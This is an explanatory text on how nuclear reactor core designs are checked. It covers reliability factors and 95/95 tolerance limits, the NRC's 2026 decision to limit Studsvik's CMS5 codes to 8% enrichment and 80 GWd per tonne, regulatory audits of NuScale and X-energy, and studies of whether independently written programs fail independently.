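The reliability factor must be at least as conservative as the uncertainty factor. In an example from the NRC's evaluation, uncertainty factors of 1.074 and 0.938 for control rod worth could lead to reliability factors of 1.10 and 0.90. A designer who predicts a rod worth of 6,000 pcm would then count on 5,400 pcm for the shutdown margin instead of 5,628.

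The uncertainty factors change slightly each time a developer corrects an error in the code or adds data. The extra room lets plants keep using the same reliability factors as long as the new uncertainty factors stay within them. The size of the extra room is a matter of judgement and has no stated probability attached to it.

For quantities measured in pcm, the factor is an amount to add or subtract. Suppose the limits for core reactivity are −315 and +345 pcm. An engineer adds at least 315 pcm to the prediction when showing that a core is not too reactive, and subtracts at least 345 pcm when showing that it is reactive enough.

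Studsvik offered its reliability factors as generic values for US pressurized water reactors, whereas the NRC had previously approved such factors plant by plant. The generic values are valid only for the approved fuel and conditions.

### The power of a single rod

Engineers build up the allowance for the hottest rod from two parts, because they usually cannot measure its power directly.

The first part is the error in the power of a whole assembly. Engineers compare predicted and measured readings from detectors inside some of the assemblies. Only the lower limit matters, because the danger is that the code underestimates the power.

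The second part is the error in the ratio of a rod's power to the average for its assembly. Studsvik estimated this error by comparing CASMO5 with rod-by-rod measurements from critical experiments, then comparing SIMULATE5 with CASMO5 for clusters of four assemblies. The NRC accepted a lower limit of −2.3% for the ratio.

Engineers combine the two parts by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If the assembly-level limit is −3.0%, the combined limit is −√(3.0² + 2.3²), or −3.8%, and the designer multiplies the predicted peaking factor by 1.038. Adding the two limits would give −5.3%. The smaller figure is justified if the two errors are independent, since both are then unlikely to be very unfavourable at once. If a single fault in the nuclear data or the model made the code underestimate the power of both the hottest assembly and the hottest rod within it, 3.8% could be too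 little.

The type of detector also matters for the hottest point along a rod. Some plants move a detector through the core and take readings at many heights. Others have four to six fixed detectors at different heights. Each fixed detector averages the power over a long section, which smooths out errors in the peak, so Studsvik had to add a correction for plants that use them.

The evidence on rod power also reflects conventional designs. Each of Studsvik's four-assembly clusters had two fresh assemblies and two that had been through about one cycle. A search program may put a fresh assembly next to one that has been through two cycles, which makes power change more sharply from rod to rod. The allowance might still be enough, but the clusters did not include that combination.

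### Factors that rest on engineering argument

Even this indirect approach doesn't work for some quantities, such as the Doppler coefficient, which is the change in reactivity as the fuel heats up. It is very hard to measure separately in a power reactor. Studsvik pointed to its code's close agreement with a Monte Carlo code and to a power change at an operating plant, after which the power swung slowly between the top and bottom of the core. These swings come from xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, and the Doppler effect dampens them. Studsvik's code correctly predicted their size and timing, which it probably could not have done with a badly wrong Doppler coefficient. The NRC accepted reliability factors that it had already approved for Virginia Power's plants.

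Plants often measure boron worth, the change in reactivity per ppm of boron, at startup. But the measurement error can be larger than the code's error, so a tolerance limit based on these measurements would mostly reflect instrument error. Studsvik again used factors from an earlier approval instead.

Studsvik based the allowance for the moderator temperature coefficient on the errors in a related coefficient, which combines the effects of warmer water and warmer fuel. Operators measure this combined coefficient at startup by changing the temperature of the whole core by a few degrees. Studsvik applied its errors to the water alone because the fuel's share of the effect is small and nearly constant.

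#### A reactor with no operating record

NuScale Power had to choose factors for a reactor that nobody had built. The reactor's core had 37 assemblies, about half the usual height, surrounded by a steel reflector 10 to 30 cm thick, compared with the 1 to 2 cm of steel typical in an ordinary reactor. The company drew on two cycles of data from Three Mile Island Unit 1, comparisons with a Monte Carlo code, and critical experiments. For many quantities, it proposed factors wider than Studsvik's generic ones.

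Some safety factors had less evidence behind them than others. The plant data for the power coefficient, which is the change in reactivity as power rises, consisted of two measurements. The allowance for the balance of power between the top and bottom of the core was based on engineering judgement. The NRC accepted both, partly because the power coefficient used a widened version of a factor it had approved before, and because operators would monitor the power balance while the reactor was running.

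NuScale planned to update its factors once it had at least ten measurements of a quantity. When the NRC asked what statistical standard it would use, NuScale committed to 95/95. Because *K* is 2.911 for ten measurements, the first update could widen a factor even if the code performed well.

The NRC also limited how far later updates could narrow two of the factors. NuScale had estimated the rod-to-assembly error by comparing codes with each other, and its figure was less conservative than Studsvik's, which included measurements. The NRC required NuScale to use Studsvik's figure in any update. It also set a minimum of 5% for the factor on delayed neutrons, the small share of neutrons that fuel releases some time after fission and that makes a reactor controllable. The underlying nuclear data are uncertain by about 5%, so a smaller allowance would understate the uncertainty.

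### Two ways to calculate an accident

Reliability factors cover errors in the core designer's predictions. The accident analysis behind the design limits also has uncertainties, such as how fast water escapes from a broken pipe and how well steam cools the rods. Analysts have two main ways to deal with these uncertainties.

The older method is to make every important assumption unfavourable. In 1974 the US government set such rules for accidents in which a reactor loses its cooling water, in Appendix K to 10 CFR 50. Analysts had to assume that the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power and that radioactive decay in the fuel produced 20% more heat than the standard values of the time. Studsvik's evaluation includes a smaller example, an accident in which control rods withdraw at startup. The reactivity that a rod adds per centimetre of travel varies along its length, but analysts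 assume the highest value for the whole movement.

The newer method, best estimate plus uncertainty, uses realistic models and treats the uncertain inputs as random. The NRC amended its rules to allow it for loss-of-coolant accidents in 1988. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. List the uncertain inputs and give each a probability distribution.
2. Draw a random value for every input and run the accident code once with that combination.
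3. Repeat this until there are 59 runs.
4. Compare the worst result, such as the highest cladding temperature, with the safety limit.

#### Why 59 runs are enough

The number comes from the statistician Samuel Wilks. According to *Nonparametric Tolerance Limits*, his procedure works for any continuous distribution, so analysts do not need to know the shape of the distribution of results.

The reasoning is the same as for sorted errors. Each run has a 95% chance of falling outside the worst 5% of outcomes, so the chance that all 59 do is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. That leaves a 95.2% chance that at least one run falls within the worst 5%, in which case the highest of the 59 results is at least as bad as 95% of all possible outcomes. With 58 runs, the confidence would be 94.9%, just short of the target.

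The number of runs does not depend on the number of uncertain inputs, because every run varies all of them at once. An accident code with 40 uncertain inputs needs 59 runs, just like one with four. Testing every combination of a high and a low value for 40 inputs would take about a trillion runs. However, 59 runs cover only one result. Reaching the same confidence jointly for two results, such as the cladding's temperature and oxidation, takes 93 runs, and for three it takes 124.

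#### How much the methods differ

Suppose that five independent uncertainties each change the peak cladding temperature by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 20 °C, and that their effects add up. The best estimate is the temperature calculated with all five at their average values.

| Method | Allowance above the best estimate |
|---|---|
| Each input at its unfavourable 95% value | 165 °C |
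| Worst of 59 random runs, on average | 103 °C |
| 39th worst of 1,000 random runs, on average | 79 °C |
| True 95th percentile | 74 °C |

Stacking the assumptions more than doubles the allowance, because it treats five unlikely events as if they always happened together. In this example, the true temperature would exceed the stacked value in only about one in 8,500 cases. The worst of 59 runs is usually too high as well, because the limit has to be set high when the sample is so small. Doing more runs will usually give a lower allowance at the same level of confidence.

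The conservative method still has advantages. An analyst needs only a safe bound for each input, not its whole distribution, and a reviewer can check the assumptions one at a time. The excess margin may also cover unforeseen effects, although nobody can say how much of it is available for them.

The main technical weakness of stacking unfavourable assumptions is that the unfavourable direction is not always obvious. At North Anna, an analyst who assumed that the worst case was dropping the control rod with the largest effect on reactivity would have missed the danger from dropping weaker rods. Random sampling can find such cases if the relevant inputs are among those sampled. Stacked assumptions can also describe an accident that could never happen, which makes it harder for operators to learn from the analysis how the plant would really behave.

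The argument for the best-estimate method depends on its input distributions. Wilks's result guarantees only that the runs represent the model and inputs that the analysts chose. If they give an input too narrow a range or leave out a physical process, all 59 runs will be wrong in the same way, and the stated confidence will be unchanged. The method is therefore strongest where there are plenty of experiments. Where data on an input are scarce, a conservative value is easier to defend. Analysts can combine the two approaches by fixing poorly known inputs at unfavourable values and sampling the rest.

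The choice affects the loading pattern because a lower calculated temperature may allow a higher limit on the peaking factor. Search programs tend to use up whatever the limit allows, so an error in the input distributions could reduce the real margin in every later core.

The guarantee also fails if analysts repeat the whole set of runs until they get an answer they like. A single set of 59 has a 4.8% chance of missing the worst 5% of outcomes. If analysts run three independent sets and report the one with the lowest maximum, the chance rises to about 14%, and to about 39% with ten sets. They can prevent this by recording the number of runs and the starting value of the random number generator before the first run.

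## Fixing where the code may be used: the 2026 decision on higher-enriched fuel

Reliability factors come from a code's past errors, so they can be trusted only for fuel and conditions like those in the data behind them. The NRC therefore approves a code for a range of applicability, meaning the materials, conditions and geometries for which it accepts the code's results. In 2017 the NRC approved CMS5, the package that contains CASMO5, CMSLINK5 and SIMULATE5, for uranium enriched up to 5% and for fuel rods with an average burnup up to 62 gigawatt-days (GWd) per tonne. The range also covered assemblies from 14 × 14 to 17 × 17 rods, fuel with up to 12% gadolinium oxide, and a list of cladding alloys.

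In January 2025 Studsvik asked the NRC to raise the enrichment limit to 10% and the burnup limit to 80 GWd per tonne. It proposed no change to the method or the generic reliability factors. *Generic Application of the Studsvik Scandpower Core Management System* (Ferrer, 2025) attributes the request to US operators' wish to refuel every 24 months instead of every 18. The longer cycle requires higher-enriched fuel, which usually reaches a higher burnup before it leaves the core.

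The NRC's *Safety Evaluation for Studsvik Topical Report SSP-14-P01/028-TR-S1*, dated April 24, 2026, allowed the full increase in burnup but raised the enrichment limit only to 8%.

### The evidence on enrichment

Studsvik first compared CASMO5 with the Monte Carlo code MCNP6 on fresh assemblies enriched to between 6 and 10%. On average, the two codes agreed to within 0.2% on the effect of boron in the water. They differed by about 3% on the effect of boron carbide control rods and by 2 to 3% on the effect of heating the fuel. The NRC staff found no significant bias that depended on enrichment.

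Studsvik took its measurements from five sets of critical experiments. One used a reactor core built for the nuclear-powered ship Otto Hahn and tested cold in 1972, with fuel enriched to 3.5 and 6.6%. CASMO5 and MCNP6 agreed on its *k* to within about 100 pcm. Studsvik also used this core to test SIMULATE5, the nodal code. In a two-dimensional calculation, SIMULATE5 came within 1% of MCNP6 for the hottest rod but differed by up to 15% for some other rods. Studsvik did not test SIMULATE5 on more highly enriched fuel. The staff accepted this because enrichment affects SIMULATE5 mostly through the cross sections that CASMO5 supplies.

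Researchers at the Kurchatov Institute ran the other four sets in the 1960s. The sets consisted of 16 arrays of fuel rods, 12 with fuel enriched to 10% and four with fuel enriched to 7.5%. The arrays did not look much like a power reactor. The rods had stainless steel cladding, most arrays were hexagonal, one was long and thin, and in three the water did not reach the top of the fuel.

CASMO5's errors on these arrays were larger and more scattered than those in the 2017 submission. The staff asked Studsvik to show that the reliability factors were still large enough. Studsvik replied that MCNP6 also disagreed with some of the experiments, which suggested that the published descriptions did not fully match what the researchers had built. It added that CASMO5 did better when it modelled the direction of scattered neutrons in more detail, suggesting that the errors came from the odd shapes of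 the arrays rather than from the enrichment.

### What the two codes had in common

Ferrer lists the calculated *k* for every array. If the true value was 1 each time, the average errors in pcm were:

| Enrichment | Arrays | CASMO5, default | CASMO5, detailed scattering | MCNP6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 4 | −40 | −330 | −330 |
| 10% | 12 | +720 | +410 | +410 |

With detailed scattering, CASMO5's averages almost match those of MCNP6, which supports Studsvik's explanation of why the two codes differed. But the error still rises by roughly 750 pcm between 7.5% and 10% enrichment, whichever code or setting is used. Detailed scattering lowered CASMO5's results by about 300 pcm at both enrichments, so it reduced the error at 10% but barely changed the rise.

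The remaining error could come from poor records of the experiments or from the nuclear data, which both codes shared. Comparing the codes cannot show which of these caused it.

There were good reasons to suspect the experiments. In the 7.5% series, CASMO5's *k* rises from 0.991 for the first array to 1.005 for the fourth, and enrichment can't be the cause because it was the same in all four. The staff also found that the documentation left out some sources of uncertainty and probably some details of the arrays. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's confirmatory calculations for the NRC, which used MCNP6 and another code system, SCALE, suggested that the experiments were less certain than documented.

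Even so, the NRC staff could not show that these problems accounted for the whole bias. If part of it came from the enrichment, the existing reliability factors might be too small.

### Why the limit is 8%

The staff then used Welch's *t*-test, which checks whether the averages of two groups differ by more than their scatter would explain. Unlike the simplest *t*-test, it does not assume that both groups are equally scattered. The statistic is

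*t* = (*X̄*₁ − *X̄*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*N*₁ + *s*₂²/*N*₂)

where *X̄*, *s* and *N* are the mean, standard deviation and size of each group.

The average error for the new experiments below 8% was comparable with that for the critical experiments in the 2017 submission and for the operating plant data. The average error for the experiments above 8% differed significantly from that for every other group.

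The NRC's evaluation does not give the values of *t*, but Ferrer's figures allow a rough version of one comparison. With CASMO5's default settings, the 12 arrays at 10% have a mean error of +722 pcm and a standard deviation of 449. The four arrays at 7.5% and the Otto Hahn core together have a mean of −91 and a standard deviation of 557. This gives *t* = 2.9, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Without the Otto Hahn core, *t* falls to 2.2 and the probability rises to about 9%. The staff had stronger evidence, because they also compared the 10% arrays with the much larger groups from 2017. However, the test treats the 12 arrays as independent, although they came from one institute and may share errors in its records.

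The reassuring result below 8% is weaker than it looks because, with only five experiments and so much scatter, the test would probably miss a true shift of several hundred pcm. The staff also relied on the agreement between codes and on the absence of any known weakness in CASMO5's method at these enrichments. Studsvik had no experiments between 7.5% and 10%, so the data cannot show where any bias begins, and the choice of 8% was a judgement.

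The staff told Studsvik about the likely limit at a meeting on December 29, 2025. One alternative was to add a penalty to the reliability factors for fuel enriched to between 8 and 10%, but someone would have had to work out and justify its size. Two weeks later, Sharpe accepted the 8% limit on Studsvik's behalf as the quickest way forward, in *SSP CMS5 PWR TR Supplement 1 L&C* (2026). Sharpe wrote that comparisons between codes seemed insufficient on their own at 10%, and that the best remedy would be new experiments with well-known uncertainties.

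The limit may have little effect on operators for now, since Ferrer thinks an enrichment of about 6.3% is more likely for a 24-month cycle. An operator can still apply to use CMS5 between 8 and 10% if it justifies the existing factors or proposes a penalty, and the NRC will review the case for that plant. Engineers who run CASMO5 alone in this range, for example to analyse a spent fuel pool, must show that its results have no significant bias.

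### Burnup beyond the measurements

Studsvik had fewer measurements for burnup, so it compared CASMO5 with SERPENT2, a Monte Carlo code that can also calculate how fuel changes as it burns. For a typical assembly, the average difference in *k* was 120 pcm at 5% enrichment and 209 pcm at 10%. In calculations for a single rod, the difference reached about 200 pcm at 80 GWd per tonne. The staff attributed this to the artificial assumption that the rod kept producing constant power after it had too little fissile material left to do so. The differences in rod power grew only slightly with burnup.

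The staff did not regard SERPENT2 as a higher-order code for this purpose, because it calculates the fuel's changing composition with much the same numerical methods as CASMO5 and the two codes used the same nuclear data. The staff therefore stressed the importance of measurements at high burnup.

The main measurements came from a test assembly that spent four cycles in the reactors at North Anna. Dominion Energy, which runs the plant, calculated that the assembly's highest-burnup rod reached an average of 72.6 GWd per tonne. Laboratory staff measured the burnup of a sample from near the middle of each of four rods, and Dominion calculated the same values using 12 versions of the model in CMS5. For three rods, the calculated values were within about 4% of the measurements. For the fourth, which was near water-filled guide tubes, they were 6.5 to 9.1% too high. The staff considered this error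 conservative.

Studsvik also cited a study in which other researchers used CASMO5 to predict how fuel samples with burnups up to 120 GWd per tonne affect reactivity. The code did well, though it slightly underpredicted the effect. But the staff could not tell from the paper how carefully the researchers had run the code, so they treated the result only as supporting evidence.

Another gap was that SIMULATE5's fuel temperature predictions had been tested against measurements only up to 50 GWd per tonne. Fuel conducts heat less well as it burns, and Studsvik showed that SIMULATE5 used the same formula for this effect as FAST, a fuel code whose developers had tested the formula beyond 80 GWd per tonne. The formula is valid up to 90 GWd per tonne for ordinary fuel, but only up to 50 for fuel that still contains gadolinium. The staff kept the old limit of 12% gadolinium oxide in fresh fuel because,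 at that concentration, almost all the gadolinium has burned away by 50 GWd per tonne, which keeps the formula within its valid range.

The staff approved 80 GWd per tonne. They found no reason for the code's accuracy to worsen between 73 and 80, and they noted that operators would keep comparing its predictions with measurements.

### Are the two decisions consistent?

The staff's decisions can be defended as consistent because the staff had evidence of a problem at 10% enrichment and none at high burnup. The burnup extension also went only about 10% beyond the North Anna measurements and covered a gradual change in fuel that engineers already understood. On this view, a regulator should stop where the data show an unexplained bias, but may go somewhat beyond the data where the trend is steady.

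A critic could answer that the staff applied different standards to agreement between codes. For enrichment above 8%, they held that agreement could not rule out an error shared by both codes. For burnup, they made agreement the main basis for approving CASMO5, even though they had just explained that SERPENT2 used the same nuclear data and similar methods. Studsvik also submitted more experiments on enrichment than on burnup, and the enrichment experiments led to the tighter limit. Without the Kurchatov arrays at 10%, the staff would not have found a bias. They might then have approved 10%, depending on how they treated the missing data.

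Studsvik had already mentioned the 72.6 GWd per tonne benchmark before the 2017 approval, but the NRC still set the limit at 62. The NRC tied that limit to the cladding types approved at the time, so it may have reflected what the fuel was licensed for rather than doubts about the code.

### Changing the code after approval

An approval also has to deal with later versions of the code. Under the conditions for CMS5, Studsvik may correct errors, add features and include new data without asking the NRC, as long as the reliability factors remain conservative. New models, solution methods and correlations (formulas fitted to data) need the NRC's approval. The NRC had clarified these rules in 2018 and made them a formal condition in the 2026 evaluation.

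A draft of the 2017 conditions required the factors "reported" in Studsvik's document to remain conservative. Studsvik asked the NRC to refer instead to factors generated with the document's method, and the staff agreed. The new wording appears to let Studsvik recalculate the factors after a change, rather than having to show that the original numbers are still large enough.

For the codes used to design the ESBWR, a boiling water reactor, the NRC set more detailed rules. Mills, Mouney and Pearson (2009), in *GE14 for ESBWR Nuclear Design Report*, list them:

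- Changes to the approved models need the NRC's approval.
- Updates that keep the core simulator compatible with other approved methods do not, if certain key results change by less than one standard deviation.
- Finer spatial or energy detail in the lattice code does not, if the uncertainties do not increase.
- Numerical changes that help a calculation converge do not.

A test based on one standard deviation is easy to apply, but if developers compare each update only with the previous version, several updates could together shift a result by much more than one standard deviation. Comparing every version with the one the NRC reviewed would prevent this.

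A correction can also invalidate an optimized design. When the ESBWR designers corrected their figures for how much the grids between fuel rods resist water flow, the predicted flow through the core fell. To improve the margins at the lower flow, they moved assemblies, changed the control rod patterns and reduced rod power within the assemblies. A pattern chosen by a search program likewise depends on the version of the code that scored it, so when engineers correct the code, they need to recalculate the pattern and may have to repeat the search.

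### Approval before validation: the Xe-100

CMS5 had decades of data from similar reactors behind it, far more than X-energy has for its Xe-100, a design for a 200-megawatt reactor cooled by helium. The fuel is in graphite balls, called pebbles, that move slowly down through the core. Operators would remove pebbles at the bottom while the reactor was running, then discard them or return them to the top. X-energy models the core with VSOP, a code for this type of reactor, and uses STAR-CCM+, a fluid dynamics program, to predict how the pebbles move.

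In *Final Safety Evaluation for X Energy LLC's Topical Report* (Philpott, 2025), the NRC staff accepted these methods for preliminary analysis only, because X-energy had not finished verifying and validating the codes. US rules allow this at the construction permit stage, when an applicant must assess the design's safety but does not yet need fully approved methods. X-energy had itself proposed barring use of the codes in a final safety analysis until the NRC approved the completed validation.

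The evaluation therefore lists what is still missing. X-energy plans to test VSOP against three sets of experiments and several higher-order codes. It also plans to test the pebble calculations against a scaled flow experiment, with a preliminary target of agreement within 10%. The staff expect the final method to include biases and uncertainties for the values it passes to the accident analysis, and a way to update them with measurements from the plant. They accepted several simplifications for the preliminary design on the understanding that this later work would measure their effect.

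This approach lets a developer advance a new design without claiming that its code is already proven. The risk is that the developer commits to the design, and perhaps starts building it, before knowing how large the code's errors are.

### Building the range into a search

Raising enrichment or burnup often improves a search program's objective, so its best patterns tend to end up close to the limits on them. Suppose a program searching for longer cycles can select fuel enriched to 10%, but the evaluation code is approved only up to 8%. The program will select the 10% fuel wherever the extra cycle length is worth more than the cost, unless engineers make the code's range of applicability a constraint.

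It is safer to make patterns outside the code's range of applicability ineligible than to penalize them in the score. A penalty works for a peaking factor because the code can be trusted to calculate how far a pattern exceeds the limit. Outside the range of applicability, the calculated score is in doubt, and a large apparent benefit could outweigh the penalty.

For enrichment, gadolinium, cladding and assembly type, engineers can leave unapproved options off the list of available fuel. Burnup depends on the pattern, so the program has to calculate it to the end of the cycle and reject any pattern in which a rod exceeds the limit. The calculated burnup also needs an allowance for error. The largest underprediction in the North Anna comparison was 3.7%, and with an error of that size, a rod calculated at 80 GWd per tonne would have reached 83. If the fuel's licence sets a lower limit than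 the code's approval, the program should use the lower one.

A core can keep each quantity within its limit and still combine them in a way nobody has tested. Studsvik's data from 63 operating cycles stopped at 4.95% enrichment, so a core with 8% fuel, maximum gadolinium and rods near 80 GWd per tonne would be inside the approved range but very different from any of those cycles. Engineers could have the program flag such designs for extra checks.

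They should also look for assumptions in the regulator's reasoning that never became formal conditions. The 2026 evaluation contains one about the reflector, the water and steel around the core. Studsvik had tested how the enrichment of nearby fuel affects the reflector's cross sections, but only up to 6.1%. The NRC staff accepted this partly because they thought placing fuel of 6.1% or more next to the reflector was improbable and impractical. They also judged the risk minimal if someone did so. But the conditions do not rule out a loading pattern like this, and a search program could select one unless it scores badly or engineers add a constraint.

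## Recalculating independently

A loading pattern that stays within a code's approved range still depends on one group's calculation. Someone in that group may have copied a dimension wrongly or analysed the wrong conditions, and using an approved code doesn't reveal either mistake. Up to three others therefore check the work: a second engineer in the same company, the plant operator if a vendor did the original calculation, and the regulator. The errors each check can catch depend on what it shares with the original calculation.

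| Check | Usually shared with the original | Can catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second engineer | Code, nuclear data, method, employer, often the input file | Copying errors, wrong cases, weak reasoning | Errors in the code or nuclear data |
| Operator with another code | The vendor's fuel data, often the nuclear data and type of method | Programming errors, poor settings, many input errors | Errors in the fuel data or shared nuclear data |
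| Regulator with its own code | The applicant's design data, often the nuclear data and type of method | The same errors, plus choices that favour the applicant | Errors in the design data or shared nuclear data |

In the United States, criterion III of the Appendix B quality assurance rules described earlier requires people other than the original designers to check a design. The checkers may review the work, repeat it with a different or simpler method, or rely on a test, and they may belong to the same organization as the designers. An engineer who reads through a colleague's calculation may spot a wrong water temperature, but will probably accept an assumption that both learned from the same manual. An engineer who builds a new input file from the fuel drawings will find more copying errors, because two people rarely mistype the same number. Neither check is likely to reveal a fault in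 the computer code if the checker and the designer use the same one.

An operator with a different code can find such faults by repeating the vendor's calculation. The operator still has to get the dimensions and composition of the fuel from the vendor, so a mistake in that data would affect both results. If the results disagree, someone has to work out which code is wrong.

The regulator's check is called a confirmatory calculation. The regulator runs it with its own tools or commissions it from another organization. The NRC, for example, commissioned Oak Ridge to do this work for the decision on higher-enriched fuel. The main advantage of a confirmatory calculation is that the people doing it gain nothing if the pattern is accepted.

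### The NRC's own codes

The NRC calculates cores with PARCS, the Purdue Advanced Reactor Core Simulator. PARCS is a nodal code, as *Multi-Cycle PWR Modeling with DRAGON and PARCS* (2025) explains. It takes its cross sections from a separate lattice code, such as Polaris in Oak Ridge's SCALE system. NRC engineers model accidents by coupling PARCS to TRACE, which calculates how water and heat move through the plant.

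The regulator's PARCS and Studsvik's SIMULATE5 are separate programs that work in much the same way. If their results agree, a programming error in either is unlikely, but both could still be wrong because of an approximation they share. PARCS can also be the program at fault. *Multi-Cycle PWR Modeling* reports that version 3.4.2 of PARCS had trouble with the cooling period between cycles when it simulated several cycles in a row.

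In *Autonomous Control Algorithms to Simulate Boiling Water Reactor Cycle Depletion*, NRC engineers Hudson, Tehrani and Yarsky (2021) describe standard TRACE/PARCS models of 12 major plant types, made so that NRC staff don't have to build a new one for every question. They consider independent analysis most valuable where uncertainty is high and the margin is low. Optimized cores tend to have low margins, so by this reasoning the NRC should recalculate them more often than conventional ones.

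### An audit of NuScale's core

The NRC staff's draft evaluation of a later NuScale design, the US460, shows what a regulator checks. The staff released the draft for discussion with an advisory committee, and it is not an official agency position. As before, the core is small and NuScale designed it with Studsvik's codes.

The staff audited NuScale's internal calculations and also ran their own. The audit confirmed, for example, that NuScale had modelled the steel reflector, which strongly affects the power distribution, as designed. Recalculating with NuScale's inputs would have repeated any mistake in how they described the reflector, so the two checks complement each other.

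| Quantity | How the staff checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power distribution and moderator temperature coefficient | Their own core calculations | Good agreement |
| Shutdown margin | Their own core calculations | Supported NuScale's values as conservative |
| Corrosion, internal pressure, fatigue and melting of fuel rods | FAST, compared with NuScale's code COPERNIC | Reasonable to good agreement |
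| Loads on assemblies in an earthquake or pipe break | LS-DYNA, compared with NuScale's code CASAC | Good agreement on bending, less on impact forces |
| Bowing of fuel rods | Hand calculation | Same result as NuScale's |

The fuel rod results are weaker evidence than they look. The staff had expected FAST and COPERNIC to agree, because the NRC had used FAST's predecessor, FRAPCON, to assess COPERNIC. They also gave FAST the same design inputs, power history and temporary changes in power that NuScale used. The agreement suggests that NuScale ran COPERNIC correctly, but the comparison could not reveal an error in the inputs and might not reveal one that both codes share.

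The staff attributed the disagreement on impact forces to a known limitation of LS-DYNA, their own tool. They could accept the design because both codes calculated forces below the limit. If an optimized core were 1% below a limit, a similar disagreement could put one result above the limit and the other below it, and the staff would have to find out which was right.

#### The missing limit

The most serious disagreement was about which quantities to limit. NuScale proposed operating limits on the total power of the hottest rod and on the balance of power between the top and bottom of the core, but none on power at the hottest point. The staff asked for that limit too. NuScale's own comparisons showed that a pronounced local peak could bring a rod closer to the point where steam starts to insulate it.

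NuScale replied that its analysis already covered such peaks. It had assumed distributions of xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, that could not occur in reality, and these raised the highest local power from 236 to 274 watts per centimetre (16%). NuScale also argued that the limit on each rod's total power would keep local power within bounds. The staff rejected this second argument because that limit does not reliably limit power at one point along the rod. They also found that the assumed distributions did not cover every shape that could occur.

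They still accepted the design without the extra limit. The average power was only 128 watts per centimetre, compared with roughly 160 to 230 in operating reactors. A local change in power also spreads more readily through such a small core, and the xenon assumption added some margin.

Reviewers raised this issue by asking whether NuScale's list of quantities was complete. Recalculating the listed quantities, however accurately, would not have raised it. A missing limit also matters more when a program chooses the pattern, because the program is not set up to keep an unlisted quantity low. Engineers searching for NuScale loading patterns could add a limit on the hottest point to the search, even though the licence would not require it.

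### A search program for the regulator

The NRC has also started to develop its own search program, BALTO (the Boiling Water Reactor Autonomous Learning Tasks Optimizer). Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a tool to optimize core designs for safety and efficiency. BALTO appears to continue the project that Hudson and colleagues presented in 2021.

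To analyse an accident in a boiling water reactor, engineers need to know where the fuel is, how far the control rods are inserted and how fast water flows through the core at that point in the cycle. NRC staff traditionally used PARCS to simulate a cycle of a particular plant. Hudson and colleagues wanted a program that would adjust the fuel between cycles, and the rods and flow during each one, until it reached an equilibrium cycle, the cycle a typical plant would settle into after using the same fuel for a long time. They considered simulated annealing, which needed about 100,000 core simulations, and neural networks, which needed about 10,000 for training. If neither worked, they planned to return to traditional methods.

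With such a program, the staff could study a new fuel before anyone applies to use it, without depending on an applicant's pattern. They would also learn which limits a search reaches first, and so where applicants' designs are likely to have the least margin.

A regulator could go further and use the program to search for patterns that meet every limit on the reload checklist but make an accident as severe as possible. One such pattern would prove the checklist incomplete. Finding none would be weaker evidence that the checklist is complete, since the search might have missed one or PARCS might not model the danger.

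The regulator could also use PARCS to look for the optimizer's curse, by comparing winning patterns with randomly picked ones as described earlier. It would need many winning patterns to distinguish the curse from ordinary differences between codes. If the regulator ran its own search with PARCS, the results would be subject to the same curse, because the search would favour patterns whose performance PARCS overestimates.

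### Does a second check multiply reliability?

If two checks each miss a serious error 10% of the time, it is tempting to conclude that both miss it only 1% of the time. That is true only if the misses are independent. If *p* is the chance that each check misses the error and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses, the chance that both miss it is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 5.5%. The second check then cuts the risk by almost half, rather than by nine-tenths.

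Software engineers have tested the assumption of independence. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a computer runs all of them and uses the majority answer. The method's supporters expected separately written programs to fail on different inputs.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

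Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the expected number of shared failures at 127 if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a test statistic of 100.5, when their chosen confidence level required only 2.33.

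About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, several programmers tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking the angle at one of them, but more than one forgot that the angle can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Using programmers from two universities did not prevent shared faults, since all those found in the preliminary analysis occurred at both.

#### The replies

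The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students. They argued that the programmers were students working without a common development process, that the testing was inadequate, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, in the cases where the critics had published failure rates. They added that a NASA experiment using a process much like the one the critics recommended had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. This is a strong reply to the claim that careless work caused the result. It does not show how much a better process would reduce shared failures, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that it did.

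Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) gives a more technical reason for caution. The missile program's launch logic combined many conditions and often needed only one of several to be true. An error in one condition then has no effect if another is true, so errors in different programs tend to show up on the same inputs. Bishop therefore thinks the missile problem may be close to a worst case. But the NASA programs had little of this masking, and shared failures still limited what voting could achieve.

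#### Why failures coincide

Bishop also describes a mathematical explanation by Eckhardt and Lee. Let *θ*(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input *x*. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both programs fail on a random input is the average of *θ*²:

average of *θ*² = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

Assuming independence leaves only the first term on the right, but the variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose half of all programs fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, and none fail on the rest. A program then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. Under independence, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but they actually fail together on 0.25%, which is 100 times more often. This can happen even if the programmers never communicate, because they find the same inputs hard.

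If the two programs come from different methods, a covariance replaces the variance. It is smaller, or even negative, when the methods tend to fail on different inputs. For the same reason, it is better to check a nodal code with a Monte Carlo code than with another nodal code. Nodal codes are most likely to be wrong where power changes sharply between neighbouring assemblies. A Monte Carlo code does not make the approximations that cause these errors, though the two codes may still share nuclear data.

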